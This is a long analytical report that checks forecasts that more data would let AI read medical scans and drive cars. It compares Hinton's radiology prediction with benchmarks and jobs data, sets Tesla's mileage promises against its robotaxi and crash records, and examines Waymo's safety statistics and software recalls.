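The best score nearly doubled in about three months. The team keeps its cases private, so memorisation probably doesn't explain the gain. Google doesn't publish what it changed between versions, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from additional scans.

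A second version of the test, in 2026, used 200 cases to compare 16 models with radiologists. The radiologists and models rated their confidence in each answer. They gained points for correct answers, lost points for wrong ones in proportion to their confidence, and got zero for "I don't know". The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. On accuracy alone, however, Gemini 3 Pro had nearly caught up with the radiologists.

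The remaining gap therefore comes largely from models' confident mistakes. Several models would have done much better if they had declined to answer more often. More scans would teach a model what diseases look like, but developers can also reduce confident mistakes by no longer rewarding guesses.

AI systems do worse on cases that clinicians choose to defeat pattern matching. *ClinEdge* (2026) gave seven systems 32 real patient cases, each with a feature that experienced doctors expected to mislead them. The best system passed 8, and all seven failed the same 11. On 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most systems picked the same wrong option. The researchers suspect that shared training data is the cause. If so, patients who ask a second chatbot will often get the same mistake, and more data from the same sources may not fix it.

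These tests show that radiologists still have an advantage on hard cases, though a much smaller one than in 2025. Because the researchers selected difficult scans, the tests can't show how often the models make mistakes on ordinary ones.

### Scans that no doctor reads

In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink. The software issues the final report on a chest X-ray without a radiologist if it is highly confident that the X-ray is normal. Radiologists report all the others.

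Louis Plesner and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, measured how much chest X-ray reporting an AI tool could take over. On X-rays of 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals, the tool flagged 99.1% of the abnormal ones, while the radiologists' original reports had caught 72.3%. But it also flagged 309 of the 429 normal X-rays, so it could have cleared only the other 120, or 7.8% of the total, without a doctor.

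Software that could safely read one X-ray in thirteen is a real achievement, but that is a very small fraction of the work. A system can be highly reliable if it handles only a small share of cases, so the useful question is how fast that share grows.

### Why radiologists are still in demand

The job claim is easier to check. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% over the past ten years. In May 2026 there were 7,469 open job postings, 1,470 of them open for more than 60 days. Average pay was $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. Gans gives a lower figure of $520,000, still 48% above the 2015 average, and reports that US training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025.

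Radiology training takes five or six years, and there were somewhat under 1,200 places a year. If the country had followed Hinton's advice and stopped training radiologists for only five years, it would have ended up with perhaps 5,000 fewer of them. A trainee radiologist wrote in The New Republic of knowing at least a few people who had chosen other careers because of such predictions.

One explanation for the demand is that doctors order more scans. Radiologists' caseloads rose 25% between 2018 and early 2025, as the population aged and more people had health insurance. Quiroz-Gutierrez also credits AI tools that make imaging faster and cheaper, and doctors tend to order more scans when they cost less. NIH's *Machine learning analysis of CT scans* (2026) notes that the number of radiologists has not kept up with the use of CT.

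Radiologists also do more than read images. Diagnosis takes only about a third of their time, according to an analysis by Deena Mousa that Gans summarises. They spend the rest supervising examinations, discussing results with other doctors, teaching and doing similar work. Some also carry out procedures on patients. The economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez that when software takes over one task, doctors spend more time on the others.

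Law and liability also protect radiologists' jobs. The US public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. A developer who retrains an approved model needs new approval. Private insurers hesitate to cover automated diagnosis because one faulty model could harm many more patients than one careless doctor.

The remaining explanation is that the software wasn't good enough. Most products look for one finding in one kind of image, so a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover even a modest part of a day's work.

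### Economics or capability?

Several people argue that Hinton misjudged the economics of the job rather than the technology. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says pessimists about radiology confuse the task of reading scans with the whole job. Gans calls Hinton's logic compelling, but only for the diagnostic task. *Prediction Machines* (2018), which Gans wrote with Ajay Agrawal and Avi Goldfarb, forecast that people would keep several roles in medical imaging in the short and medium term, such as choosing the image and overruling the software.

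A rough calculation can show whether economics is enough to explain the result. Suppose software had taken over all the reading in 2018, and radiologists' other work had grown in line with the number of scans. Each scan would then need two thirds as much of their time, so a 25% rise in scans would leave 2/3 × 1.25 = 0.83 of the original work, a fall of 17%. For the work to grow by 10%, scans would have had to rise by about 65%.

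Automatic reading would have made scans cheaper, which might well have created some of that extra demand. But the calculation suggests that radiologists would still have faced real pressure if the image-reading claim had come true on time and hospitals had acted on it. Their jobs are secure partly because software did not take over the reading.

The law cannot be the whole reason for that. Even if a Danish hospital had been completely free to use the tool that Plesner's group tested, it would still have sent more than nine in ten X-rays to a doctor. Medical conservatism, which Hinton blamed, doesn't explain the early years well either. Caution was the right policy in 2018, because the pneumonia network was partly detecting which hospital a patient was in.

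Until about 2021, the delay was mostly due to the models' limited capability. Even models for a single finding often failed at new hospitals. Since then, economic and legal factors have explained more of the delay. The MASAI trial shows that Swedish clinics could safely do far fewer readings, and RADAR covers much of one broad type of scan. Payment rules, liability and staff shortages affect how quickly hospitals act on such results at least as much as further gains in accuracy do.

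Gans also compares radiologists to the canary in a coal mine. They seemed the most exposed profession, and since they are thriving, he thinks other workers can worry less. This inference is weak because software has so far helped with only part of the reading, and employment under those conditions is little evidence of what would happen if software did nearly all of it.

### How the two claims did

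Hinton's prediction that deep learning would read images better than radiologists within five years failed. In 2021 no system read scans in general better than radiologists, and those that seemed to do so on a single finding often relied on shortcuts. Hinton had allowed that it might take ten years, and on that timescale the prediction has been partly fulfilled. Software now outperforms most radiologists in a test on abdominal CT scans and can replace a second reader for most mammograms, but radiologists remain ahead on difficult scans when scoring takes confidence into account. More data was a large part of the cause, as Hinton had said, though much of it became usable only through new methods.

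Hinton's claim about radiologists' jobs has not come true. He gave it as advice rather than a forecast, but the advice made sense only if the need for new radiologists was about to disappear, and that need has grown.

Sceptics have a mixed record too. The forecast in *Prediction Machines* has held so far, although "short and medium term" is too vague to make this a demanding test. In 2025 Gans also wrote that AI was "far, far away" from diagnosing an image without a prompt about what to look for. About a year later, RADAR was checking abdominal scans for 146 findings at once. It works from a fixed list and covers one part of the body, so Gans was not entirely wrong, but AI was closer than he suggested.

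It is too early to judge Hinton's revised forecast that AI will interpret most medical images while radiologists check the results. Tripling his original five-year timeline gives 2031, though he told his interviewer he would be "foolish to say exactly a factor of three".

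## What became of the forecasts that more miles would deliver self-driving cars?

Most forecasts about self-driving cars, like Hinton's about radiology, included a date but no amount of data. Musk, the exception, named a number of miles in 2016 and a larger one in 2026, so Tesla is the clearest test of whether driving data removes the hard cases.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has kept the longest public record of these forecasts. He published his own on 1 January 2018 and has reviewed them every New Year since. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) also revisits twenty predictions that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had come due, and he counts none as fulfilled, even late. His count is strict because he doesn't consider a car self-driving if remote staff help it out of trouble, as they do at Waymo.

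The table lists the main dated promises. Several come from Brooks (2023), Hetzner's *Elon Musk praises the ‘exponential improvement’ he’s seeing in Tesla’s full self-driving* (2025) and Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026). The others come from the forecasters' own speeches, announcements and investor calls.

| Who and when | Promise | Source | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, September 2012 | Ordinary people will experience self-driving cars within five years | Speech at the signing of California's self-driving law | Partly delivered: Waymo, Google's successor project, began rides without a driver in 2019, in one Phoenix suburb |
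| Ford, August 2016 | Cars without a steering wheel or pedals, for ride-hailing fleets in limited areas, by 2021 | Ford's announcement; Brooks | Not delivered: Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo, in 2022 |
| Musk, October 2016 | A Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Call with reporters | Not delivered by that date or for years afterwards |
| GM, November 2017 | Robotaxis at scale in dense cities in 2019 | Presentation to investors | Not delivered: GM's subsidiary Cruise ran a small service from 2022 and closed in 2024 |
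| Musk, April 2019 | A million robotaxis in 2020 | Hetzner | Not delivered: none in 2020, about 1,300 in December 2026 |
| Musk, July 2020 | The basic functions for driving anywhere without a person will be complete that year | Video message to a Shanghai conference | Not delivered |
| Musk, January 2022 | Full Self-Driving will be safer than a human that year | Earnings call | Not delivered: it still needed a supervising driver |
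| Musk, January 2025 | Unsupervised driving in Texas in 2025 | Hetzner | Partly delivered: in 2026, and only in Tesla's own taxis |
| Musk, October 2025 | 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of the year | Brooks | Not delivered: by November he was promising to double a fleet of about 30 |
| Musk, by May 2026 | Unsupervised driving in customers' cars in the last quarter of 2026 at the earliest | Electrek | Tesla has moved the date |
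| Tesla, October 2026 | The same by the second quarter of 2027, inside Robotaxi zones | Lambert | Not yet due |

Ford and GM promised vehicles but did not claim that a certain amount of driving data would make them work. Their failures are therefore better evidence of optimism about dates than of what data can do.

### Why Argo and Cruise closed

Ford and Volkswagen had put $3.6 billion into Argo by the time they shut it down. According to Brooks, Ford decided that keeping 2,000 people on the problem was not the best way to serve its customers.

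Cruise got further. Brooks took three of its driverless rides in San Francisco one evening in May 2022. The service ran from about 10:30 at night to 5 in the morning, in good weather, and avoided the most crowded districts. The cars tended to make three right turns rather than a left turn across traffic, and a trip took about twice as long as one with a human driver. Cruise had about 32 cars in the service and was losing $5 million a day.

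In October 2023 a Cruise car struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit, then dragged the person underneath it while pulling over. The company was not fully open about the incident, and the authorities took its cars off the streets. GM suspended the service and closed Cruise in December 2024.

The crash was a long-tail event, since few recordings of ordinary driving show a person trapped under the car. But Cruise also lost the trust of its regulators and the patience of its owner. The two closures show that a company losing almost $2 billion a year may be shut down before it can drive more miles, not that more miles would have failed to fix the cars.

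### The sceptics' dates

Brooks wrote his 2018 forecasts in the form "no earlier than". Five of them concern driverless taxis in the United States.

| What Brooks forecast | No earlier than | Record |
|---|---|---|
| A service in a major city between fixed stops, with limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Held |
| A wider service in 10 major cities, with cars that people also drive at other times | 2025 | Held: Waymo was in five cities at the end of 2025 |
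| The same in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | Not yet due |
| A service in one major city with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points | 2032 | Failed on an ordinary reading |
| Services on all streets in Cambridgeport, Massachusetts, and Greenwich Village, New York | 2035 | Not yet due |

A forecast of this form cannot fail if the thing never happens, so it is a safe one for a sceptic to make. Brooks took a real risk only with the 2032 date. He conceded in January 2025 that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like" what he had forecast, eight years ahead of his date. He objects to calling the forecast a miss because Waymo's staff advise the cars remotely and the app sometimes chooses where to stop.

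The objection about stopping places has some merit, because Brooks had asked for arbitrary ones. The objection about staff is weaker, because his 2019 note ruled out a person operating the car remotely, and he accepts that Waymo's staff give high-level instructions rather than drive. A service very like the one he described came to San Francisco about five years after GM's date and eight years before his.

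Brooks was also too quick to dismiss Tesla. In January 2026 he wrote that its planned taxi without a steering wheel was "years away from any realistic deployment". Tesla put that car, the Cybercab, into service in Austin about eight months later, on 3 September, according to 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*, a Chinese report on Tesla's quarterly results. Tesla may still fail to build a large business from it.

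The psychologist Gary Marcus said in a 2016 interview that learned systems do well in common situations and badly in rare ones, because they memorise instead of reasoning. His examples were snow, rain, parades and New York drivers. He quotes the interview in *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven’t Earned Their Stripes*. He returned to the point in August 2023, after a driverless car got stuck in wet concrete: "No matter how much data these things are trained on, there's always something new."

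Events that autumn seemed to support Marcus's forecast. Sceptics felt vindicated when the authorities ordered robotaxis off the streets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024). Yet Marcus had already conceded that snow and rain were less of a problem than in 2016, and Waymo's cars have since driven more than 200 million miles without a driver. His forecast therefore counts as "partly delivered". New oddities keep turning up and people still have to help the cars, but he was wrong to say that the approach could not extend to driving in the streets.

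### How a mile becomes training data

Tesla's counter records the miles that customers' cars drive with Full Self-Driving (FSD) switched on, but a mile is not itself a training example. Each car has about eight cameras, and uploading all their footage would overwhelm any network, so engineers write triggers, small programs that run in the car and save a short clip when something interesting happens. For example, the driver may take over from the software or brake hard, or a new version running silently in the background may plan something different from what the driver does.

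The car uploads the clip. Tesla's staff and labelling programs work out the right answer, and engineers add the clip to the training set. They train a new version, send it out to the fleet, and look for the next kind of failure. At a computer vision conference in 2021, Karpathy described one dataset made this way. Tesla used 221 triggers to collect about a million ten-second clips, which is only about 2,800 hours of driving from a fleet that covered millions of miles a day.

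This is targeted data, and the fleet's main use is to find it. Ten billion miles matter more as chances to meet something rare than as a volume of training material. The counter measures those chances poorly because it leaves out the miles that owners drive themselves, which can also yield clips. It also counts a mile in 2026 the same as one in 2023, although better software makes fewer mistakes to learn from.

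In Hetzner's figures, which owners submitted to a tracking website, two versions of FSD from late 2024 differed sharply in cities. The distance between critical interventions rose from 21 miles with the earlier version to 40 with the later one, so a given number of city miles produced about half as many serious failures for the engineers to study.

The same website showed highway distance rising from 85 miles to 724, which Musk called "exponential improvement". But some of the older versions dated from before September 2024, when Tesla replaced its hand-written highway rules with a single neural network. Counted from that change, progress was much closer to linear. The new software also ran only on cars with Tesla's newer computer. Much of the jump therefore came from changes in method and hardware, and Tesla publishes nothing that would let outsiders separate their effect from that of extra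 miles.

### Six billion miles, then ten

In July 2016 Musk published a plan for Tesla in which he expected worldwide regulatory approval to require "something on the order of 6 billion miles". The fleet was then gathering about 3 million miles a day, and at that pace would have reached 6 billion in early 2022. In January 2026 he put the data needed for "safe unsupervised self-driving" at 10 billion miles. Regulatory approval and a car's competence are different things, so he could have been right about one and wrong about the other, though Electrek calls the change a moved goalpost.

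The 2016 forecast did badly on its own terms. The FSD fleet passed 6 billion miles in about October 2025, but no worldwide approval for unsupervised driving followed. A year later, according to 苏, nine European Union countries allowed FSD, and only the supervised version.

Musk did not make clear in 2026 whether the 10 billion miles were supervised miles. Carscoops and Electrek assumed they were and used Tesla's public counter. They were probably right, because Tesla had no other total near that size. If only unsupervised miles counted, Tesla would have about a thousandth of what it needs.

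The supervised fleet's daily mileage doubled in the first four months of 2026, from 14 million miles to 29 million. The fleet passed 10 billion total miles in early May, about two months sooner than Electrek had projected, with 3.7 billion of them in cities. The total is now about 16 billion if the daily pace has held, but customers' cars still need a driver who watches the road.

### Unsupervised driving in small zones

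Tesla's taxi service has progressed toward unsupervised driving faster than its customers' cars. It started in Austin in June 2025 with 10 to 12 cars and a Tesla employee in the front passenger seat. By July 2026 it had driven 380,000 miles without supervision. In August, Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the whole Austin fleet appeared to be unsupervised. The unsupervised total reached 1 million miles by early September, according to Dow (2026) in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*, and nearly 2 million by the end of that month.

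On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, points out that Tesla did not say whether this includes supervised rides. 常岩CY (2026), in *特斯拉Robotaxi车队累计行驶里程超1609万公里*, a post on the Chinese site Sina, cites Tesla's own counter, which showed about 80,000 miles a day in mid-October and 230,000 in early December. If daily mileage grew steadily between those dates, the miles driven in that period plus the earlier 2 million come to roughly 9 million. The total could therefore be almost entirely unsupervised miles, as long as the daily figures are too.

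Tesla's fleet has grown to more than 1,300 vehicles by a crowd-sourced count, but it is spread thinly. *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the company had 34 cars in October to cover its enlarged Houston zone. In the San Francisco Bay Area every car still carries a safety driver, which Lambert attributes to Tesla's reluctance to give California the data required for a driverless permit.

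Since 2016 Musk had been selling cars on the promise that they would take owners anywhere while they slept, but Tesla has now narrowed that promise to these zones. On the October earnings call, its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said unsupervised driving would reach customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027. He described owners adding their cars to the taxi fleet that Tesla manages, so a car would drive itself only where Robotaxi already runs.

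On the same call, Tesla said it was trying to get Cybercabs to customers by the end of 2026. As Dow (2026) points out in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, customers would have no way to drive the car themselves, and it cannot yet drive itself for them. Tesla also skipped a popular shareholder question about upgrading older cars, according to Lambert (2026) in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*. More miles will not replace the weaker computer in those cars, which already missed out on the best software in 2024.

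### Tesla's crash figures

In May, Tesla's safety page listed one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD engaged, compared with one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver. That makes FSD look eight times safer.

Most FSD miles are on highways, where crashes are rarer, as critics point out, but this probably explains only a small part of the gap. Suppose that a city mile is four times as dangerous as a highway mile, and that ordinary drivers do two thirds of their miles off the highway, compared with 37% for FSD. Human drivers with FSD's mix of roads would then go about 940,000 miles between major collisions instead of 660,000, and FSD would still look more than five times safer.

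Two other objections matter more. Tesla counts crashes by different rules from the federal data it compares itself with. A person is also watching the road during every one of those miles, ready to prevent a collision. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often the software would crash alone, which is what the forecast was about.

Raw crash counts can mislead in the other direction. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, reports a record 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in July 2026, four of them fatal. But if the fleet kept up its spring pace, it drove about 900 million miles that month, counting FSD alone. US roads average a little over one death per 100 million miles, so four fatal crashes would be low for that distance, though people were supervising and most of the miles were on highways.

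*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a critic's newsletter, gives better evidence of a problem. In the first nine months of 2026, crashes in which an airbag deployed rose 186% on city streets and 160% on highways from a year earlier, and Motorhead calculates that crashes grew faster than miles. Part of the rise must come from more city driving, which made up 42% of miles in October, up from 36% a year before. The counts don't establish the headline's claim, because they include no comparison with people driving the same roads.

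The taxis' crash record is the most direct evidence. Tesla reported 14 crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, in the Austin fleet's first 800,000 miles or so, to February 2026. Electrek puts this at about four times the human rate in similar conditions. With so few crashes, the true ratio could be anywhere from about half that to nearly double. Robotaxi operators must also report minor bumps that a human driver might never mention. Still, a Tesla employee was aboard for most of those miles to prevent crashes.

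In July Elluswamy said the 380,000 unsupervised miles had brought "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Even if "notable" means a major collision, this is weak evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers. An average human driver, with one such collision every 660,000 miles, would have a 56% chance of driving 380,000 miles without one. It would take about 2 million miles without a major collision to be reasonably confident that the cars beat that rate.

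Tesla now has enough unsupervised miles for a real comparison, if it publishes the crashes in full. So far outsiders depend on heavily redacted federal records. Motorhead found five interventions by remote operators in the latest of these records. Hill and Parkinson (2026) also raise the redactions as a limit in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

### Late, or wrong?

A defender of Musk can make a respectable case that the 10-billion-mile forecast was merely early. He wrote that the miles were needed, not that they would be enough on the day the fleet reached them. Engineers have to train on the data and then test the result, and in January Electrek, a persistent critic, expected this to take until at least a year after his statement. A year after the fleet passed 10 billion miles is May 2027, which falls within Tesla's current target. Unsupervised driving grew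 quickly in the months after the fleet passed the threshold, and Electrek calls FSD significantly better than it was a year earlier.

The main difficulty for this defence is that most of Tesla's taxis run in Texas and Florida, where the law places few restrictions on driverless cars. If the fleet's data had taught the software to handle rare situations, Tesla could run the taxis throughout both states. It keeps them to mapped zones and mostly off highways, even though most of FSD's supervised driving is on highways. A cautious company might do this while it checks the software street by street, but the need for checking is a sign that the miles have not settled whether the software can handle rare situations.

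The case for calling the forecast "late" also depends on reading "needed" strictly, so that even 20 billion miles without success would not count against the forecast.

Of the four tests, the forecast has partly met the one for performance, since cars now carry passengers with nobody supervising from inside, though their safety is unproven. Musk set no date, so that test does not apply. He set no conditions either, and Tesla has achieved this performance only in narrow ones. On cause, the miles surely helped engineers find failures, but over the same period a neural network replaced the highway rules and the cars got a newer computer. Tesla's small zones also reduce how many rare cases its taxis meet.

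The forecast counts as partly delivered for Tesla's taxis but, so far, not delivered for the customers who bought the cars that collected the data. The taxi rating would drop to "not delivered" if full crash records showed that the unsupervised cars did worse than human drivers on the same streets. It would improve if Tesla expanded the service to whole cities, including highways, and the crash rate stayed low.

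## How did Waymo reach driverless service, and what part did data play?

Waymo is the best place to look for evidence that the hard cases of driving have yielded. By the end of June 2026 it had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. Tesla's taxis have driven at most about 10 million miles unsupervised. Waymo also publishes its crash data in enough detail for outsiders to recalculate the results.

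### The crash record

Waymo compares its record with an estimate of the crashes that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Kind of crash | Human drivers (estimate) | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% fewer |
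| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% fewer |

The totals in the first three rows are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The gap in serious crashes is too large to be luck. Even if Waymo's true rate were nine serious crashes over this distance, that would still be about 85% fewer than human drivers have.

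Rear-end collisions now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Waymo doesn't publish who was at fault, but in many of these another driver probably ran into the back of a Waymo car. Better software can prevent only some of these crashes.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo must report even minor bumps to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), while human drivers often don't report them. The comparison therefore focuses on crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags, which are less likely to go unreported. To calculate the human crash rate, Waymo's researchers divide the number of crashes in police records for the counties where the service runs by the miles that passenger vehicles drove there. They leave out freeways, where Waymo has driven too little for a comparison.

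They then adjust for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to the police. They also give more weight to the parts of a city where Waymo drives most, because human crash rates vary widely by location. The benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. The adjustment for unreported crashes favours Waymo, but without it Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes.

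Several peer-reviewed papers cover the method and the earlier mileage. Scanlon and colleagues (2024) built the benchmarks. Kusano and colleagues applied them to Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles in 2024 and to 56.7 million in 2025. The 2025 paper also split the crashes into 11 types. Waymo uses the same methods for the current total. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), in a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, counted insurance claims over 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property damage claims than for human drivers and no injury claims.

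A later Swiss Re comparison, covering 25 million miles, found that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent models. The age of the cars therefore explains very little of the difference.

According to Quartz, critics point out that the cars use only city roads Waymo has already mapped, that severe crashes are too rare to give large counts, and that much of the evidence comes from Waymo or its partners. The first point limits where the result applies but doesn't undermine the comparison, since the human drivers are on similar streets in the same cities. The third matters less because the crash reports and mileage are public.

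None of the five cities in the comparison has much snow. Waymo can also stop its service during a storm, while the human records include people who drove through it and crashed. This makes Waymo look safer, though surely not by enough to produce a 95% difference.

The benchmark also includes drunk, speeding and distracted drivers. A car that obeys the speed limit and is never distracted avoids many crashes without having learned anything about rare situations. Waymo's low crash rate is strong evidence that it drives more safely than people on these streets, but weaker evidence that it has learned to handle rare situations.

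### What the total can show about deaths

Suppose that a car has a small chance p of a fatal failure in each mile, and that the chance is the same for every mile. Then

chance of no failures in n miles = (1 - p)^n ≈ e^(-pn)

If a failure rate of p per mile would give less than a 5% chance of driving n miles without a failure, then such a record is good evidence that the true rate is lower than p. That chance is e^(-pn), which equals 0.05 when pn is about 3. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n miles without a failure is therefore about 3/n.

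In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied this to driving. The US then had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would have to drive 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse. To show that its death rate was a tenth of the human rate, it would have to drive 2.75 billion miles without a death.

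Waymo's total as of June 2026 was just short of 275 million miles, and at that spring's pace the fleet would have passed 275 million in early July. Those miles included fatal crashes. In January 2025 a speeding driver hit vehicles waiting at a San Francisco traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. That September a motorcyclist died in Tempe, Arizona, after hitting the back of a Waymo. Neither death suggests that the software drove badly, but a fair comparison has to count both, because the death rate for human drivers also includes deaths that the other driver caused.

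One death raises the mileage needed to about 435 million, and two raise it to about 580 million. Waymo's count of three serious crashes includes any deaths, so there were at most three fatal crashes, unless there were others among the cases for which it couldn't obtain a police report. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance. These numbers are too small to distinguish Waymo's death rate from an average driver's, and Waymo doesn't yet report deaths separately. The national rate is also only a rough comparison, because it includes rural roads and freeways.

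Given the serious-injury figures, Waymo's cars are very likely involved in fewer deaths too, unless their rare serious crashes are unusually deadly. Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations are useful evidence about the mistakes people make, but they can't reveal fatal mistakes that only a machine would make.

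### The parts besides training data

Waymo began driverless service after far fewer miles of driving than Tesla has since accumulated. By early 2020, months before it opened driverless rides to the general public in Phoenix, its cars had covered about 20 million miles on public roads. By the spring of 2026, Tesla's supervised fleet was driving more than that every day.

Sensors made up some of the difference. As well as cameras, Waymo's cars have radar, which measures how fast objects are moving, and lidar, which measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses. A system with only cameras must learn to judge distance from examples, and may misjudge an object unlike anything it has trained on. Lidar measures the distance to an overturned lorry the same way it does to a parked car. The software can then avoid the lorry without recognising it, so the builders don't need examples of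 every strange object that might block a road.

Waymo also makes detailed maps of the lanes, kerbs, crossings and traffic lights in an area before it carries passengers there, so the software doesn't have to work all of them out from camera images. Engineers can quickly change a map to keep cars away from a street. But the maps don't help with cones that somebody put out an hour ago.

Waymo also relies on simulation and had simulated more than 10 billion miles by 2019. Part of this is targeted data, because models can train on scenes that engineers choose to create. The rest is testing, which catches faults in new software before it reaches the road.

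In ambiguous situations, Waymo's software can send a question to the company's remote staff. This lets the cars handle hard cases before the software has learned to handle them alone. Waymo says this remote assistance is part of the reason it has been able to grow safely.

The last part is the operating domain, meaning the places and conditions in which the cars drive. Waymo was running in 15 US cities by November 2026, and it begins in each with closed-course trials, followed by phased testing on public roads (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Adding one city at a time keeps the distribution shift small at each step. Excluding difficult conditions can help even more. Suppose storms take up 1% of a service's hours but cause half of its dangerous failures. Stopping during storms would halve the failures and lose 1% of the hours. On the learning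 curve that Li Auto's researchers measured, halving the error would take about 40 times the data.

### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. Waymo's cars got worse at handling this common situation after a software update. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained that its software had a feature to stop cars from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. The feature caused no trouble with school buses until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on because the software classified them as blocking it.

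Waymo traced the first known case of one of its cars illegally passing a school bus to 22 September. It installed a fix in every car between 5 and 17 November. By then police had issued 12 citations, and no car had hit anyone. In December it recalled 3,067 vehicles by issuing a formal notice of the software defect, which did not require taking the cars to a garage. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

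The Austin school district had counted 23 school bus violations by late January, some of them after the recall, according to Education Week (2026). *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes one of them. On 12 January an empty Waymo correctly stopped for a bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, as did five human drivers.

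NHTSA found that most of the school bus incidents it had identified came after Waymo finished installing the fix, and in November 2026 it opened a new query into 2,895 vehicles to establish why, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA has not yet ruled on whether the fix was adequate, and the NTSB is still investigating. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no citations since March. If so, the problem took about six months to fix.

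An update made one part of the software interfere with another, and on 12 January a person made the mistake, so a shortage of school bus recordings doesn't explain much of this episode. More varied tests before the August release would have been a better defence than more miles. The episode also weakens the calculation about deaths, because the 3/n rule assumes a constant failure rate, while Waymo's total mileage combines many versions of the software. A new release can bring back a failure that earlier miles seemed to have ruled out.

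### Flooded roads and closed lanes

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected that the water might be too deep, slowed down and drove in anyway. Waymo recalled all 3,791 of its driverless vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), it used weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. Waymo made these changes on the day of the incident, faster than it could have collected flood recordings and trained on them.

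Waymo called the measure interim and said it was working on "additional software safeguards", according to Traffic Technology Today. NHTSA asked it to file an amended report once it could describe the final remedy. There is no public sign of one, and the autumn's events suggest that the problem remains. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that on 18 November several Waymos caused traffic jams because they couldn't get through flooded streets, and that the company paused its service in the city. Five days later it paused service across the Bay Area before the next storm arrived (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026).

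Closed freeway lanes have been harder to handle. In April, six Waymos in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving, made operational changes and then resumed it. In May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where crews were working. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo then installed software that recognised such zones better, gave remote workers more ways to help, and returned to the freeways on 25 June.

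This attempt to make the software handle the hard case didn't work. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo recorded 11 more incidents with closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision. California barred the company from its freeways on 11 November. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo left the freeways in its other markets too. Waymo also recalled 4,488 vehicles, and the remedy for now is to stay off freeways.

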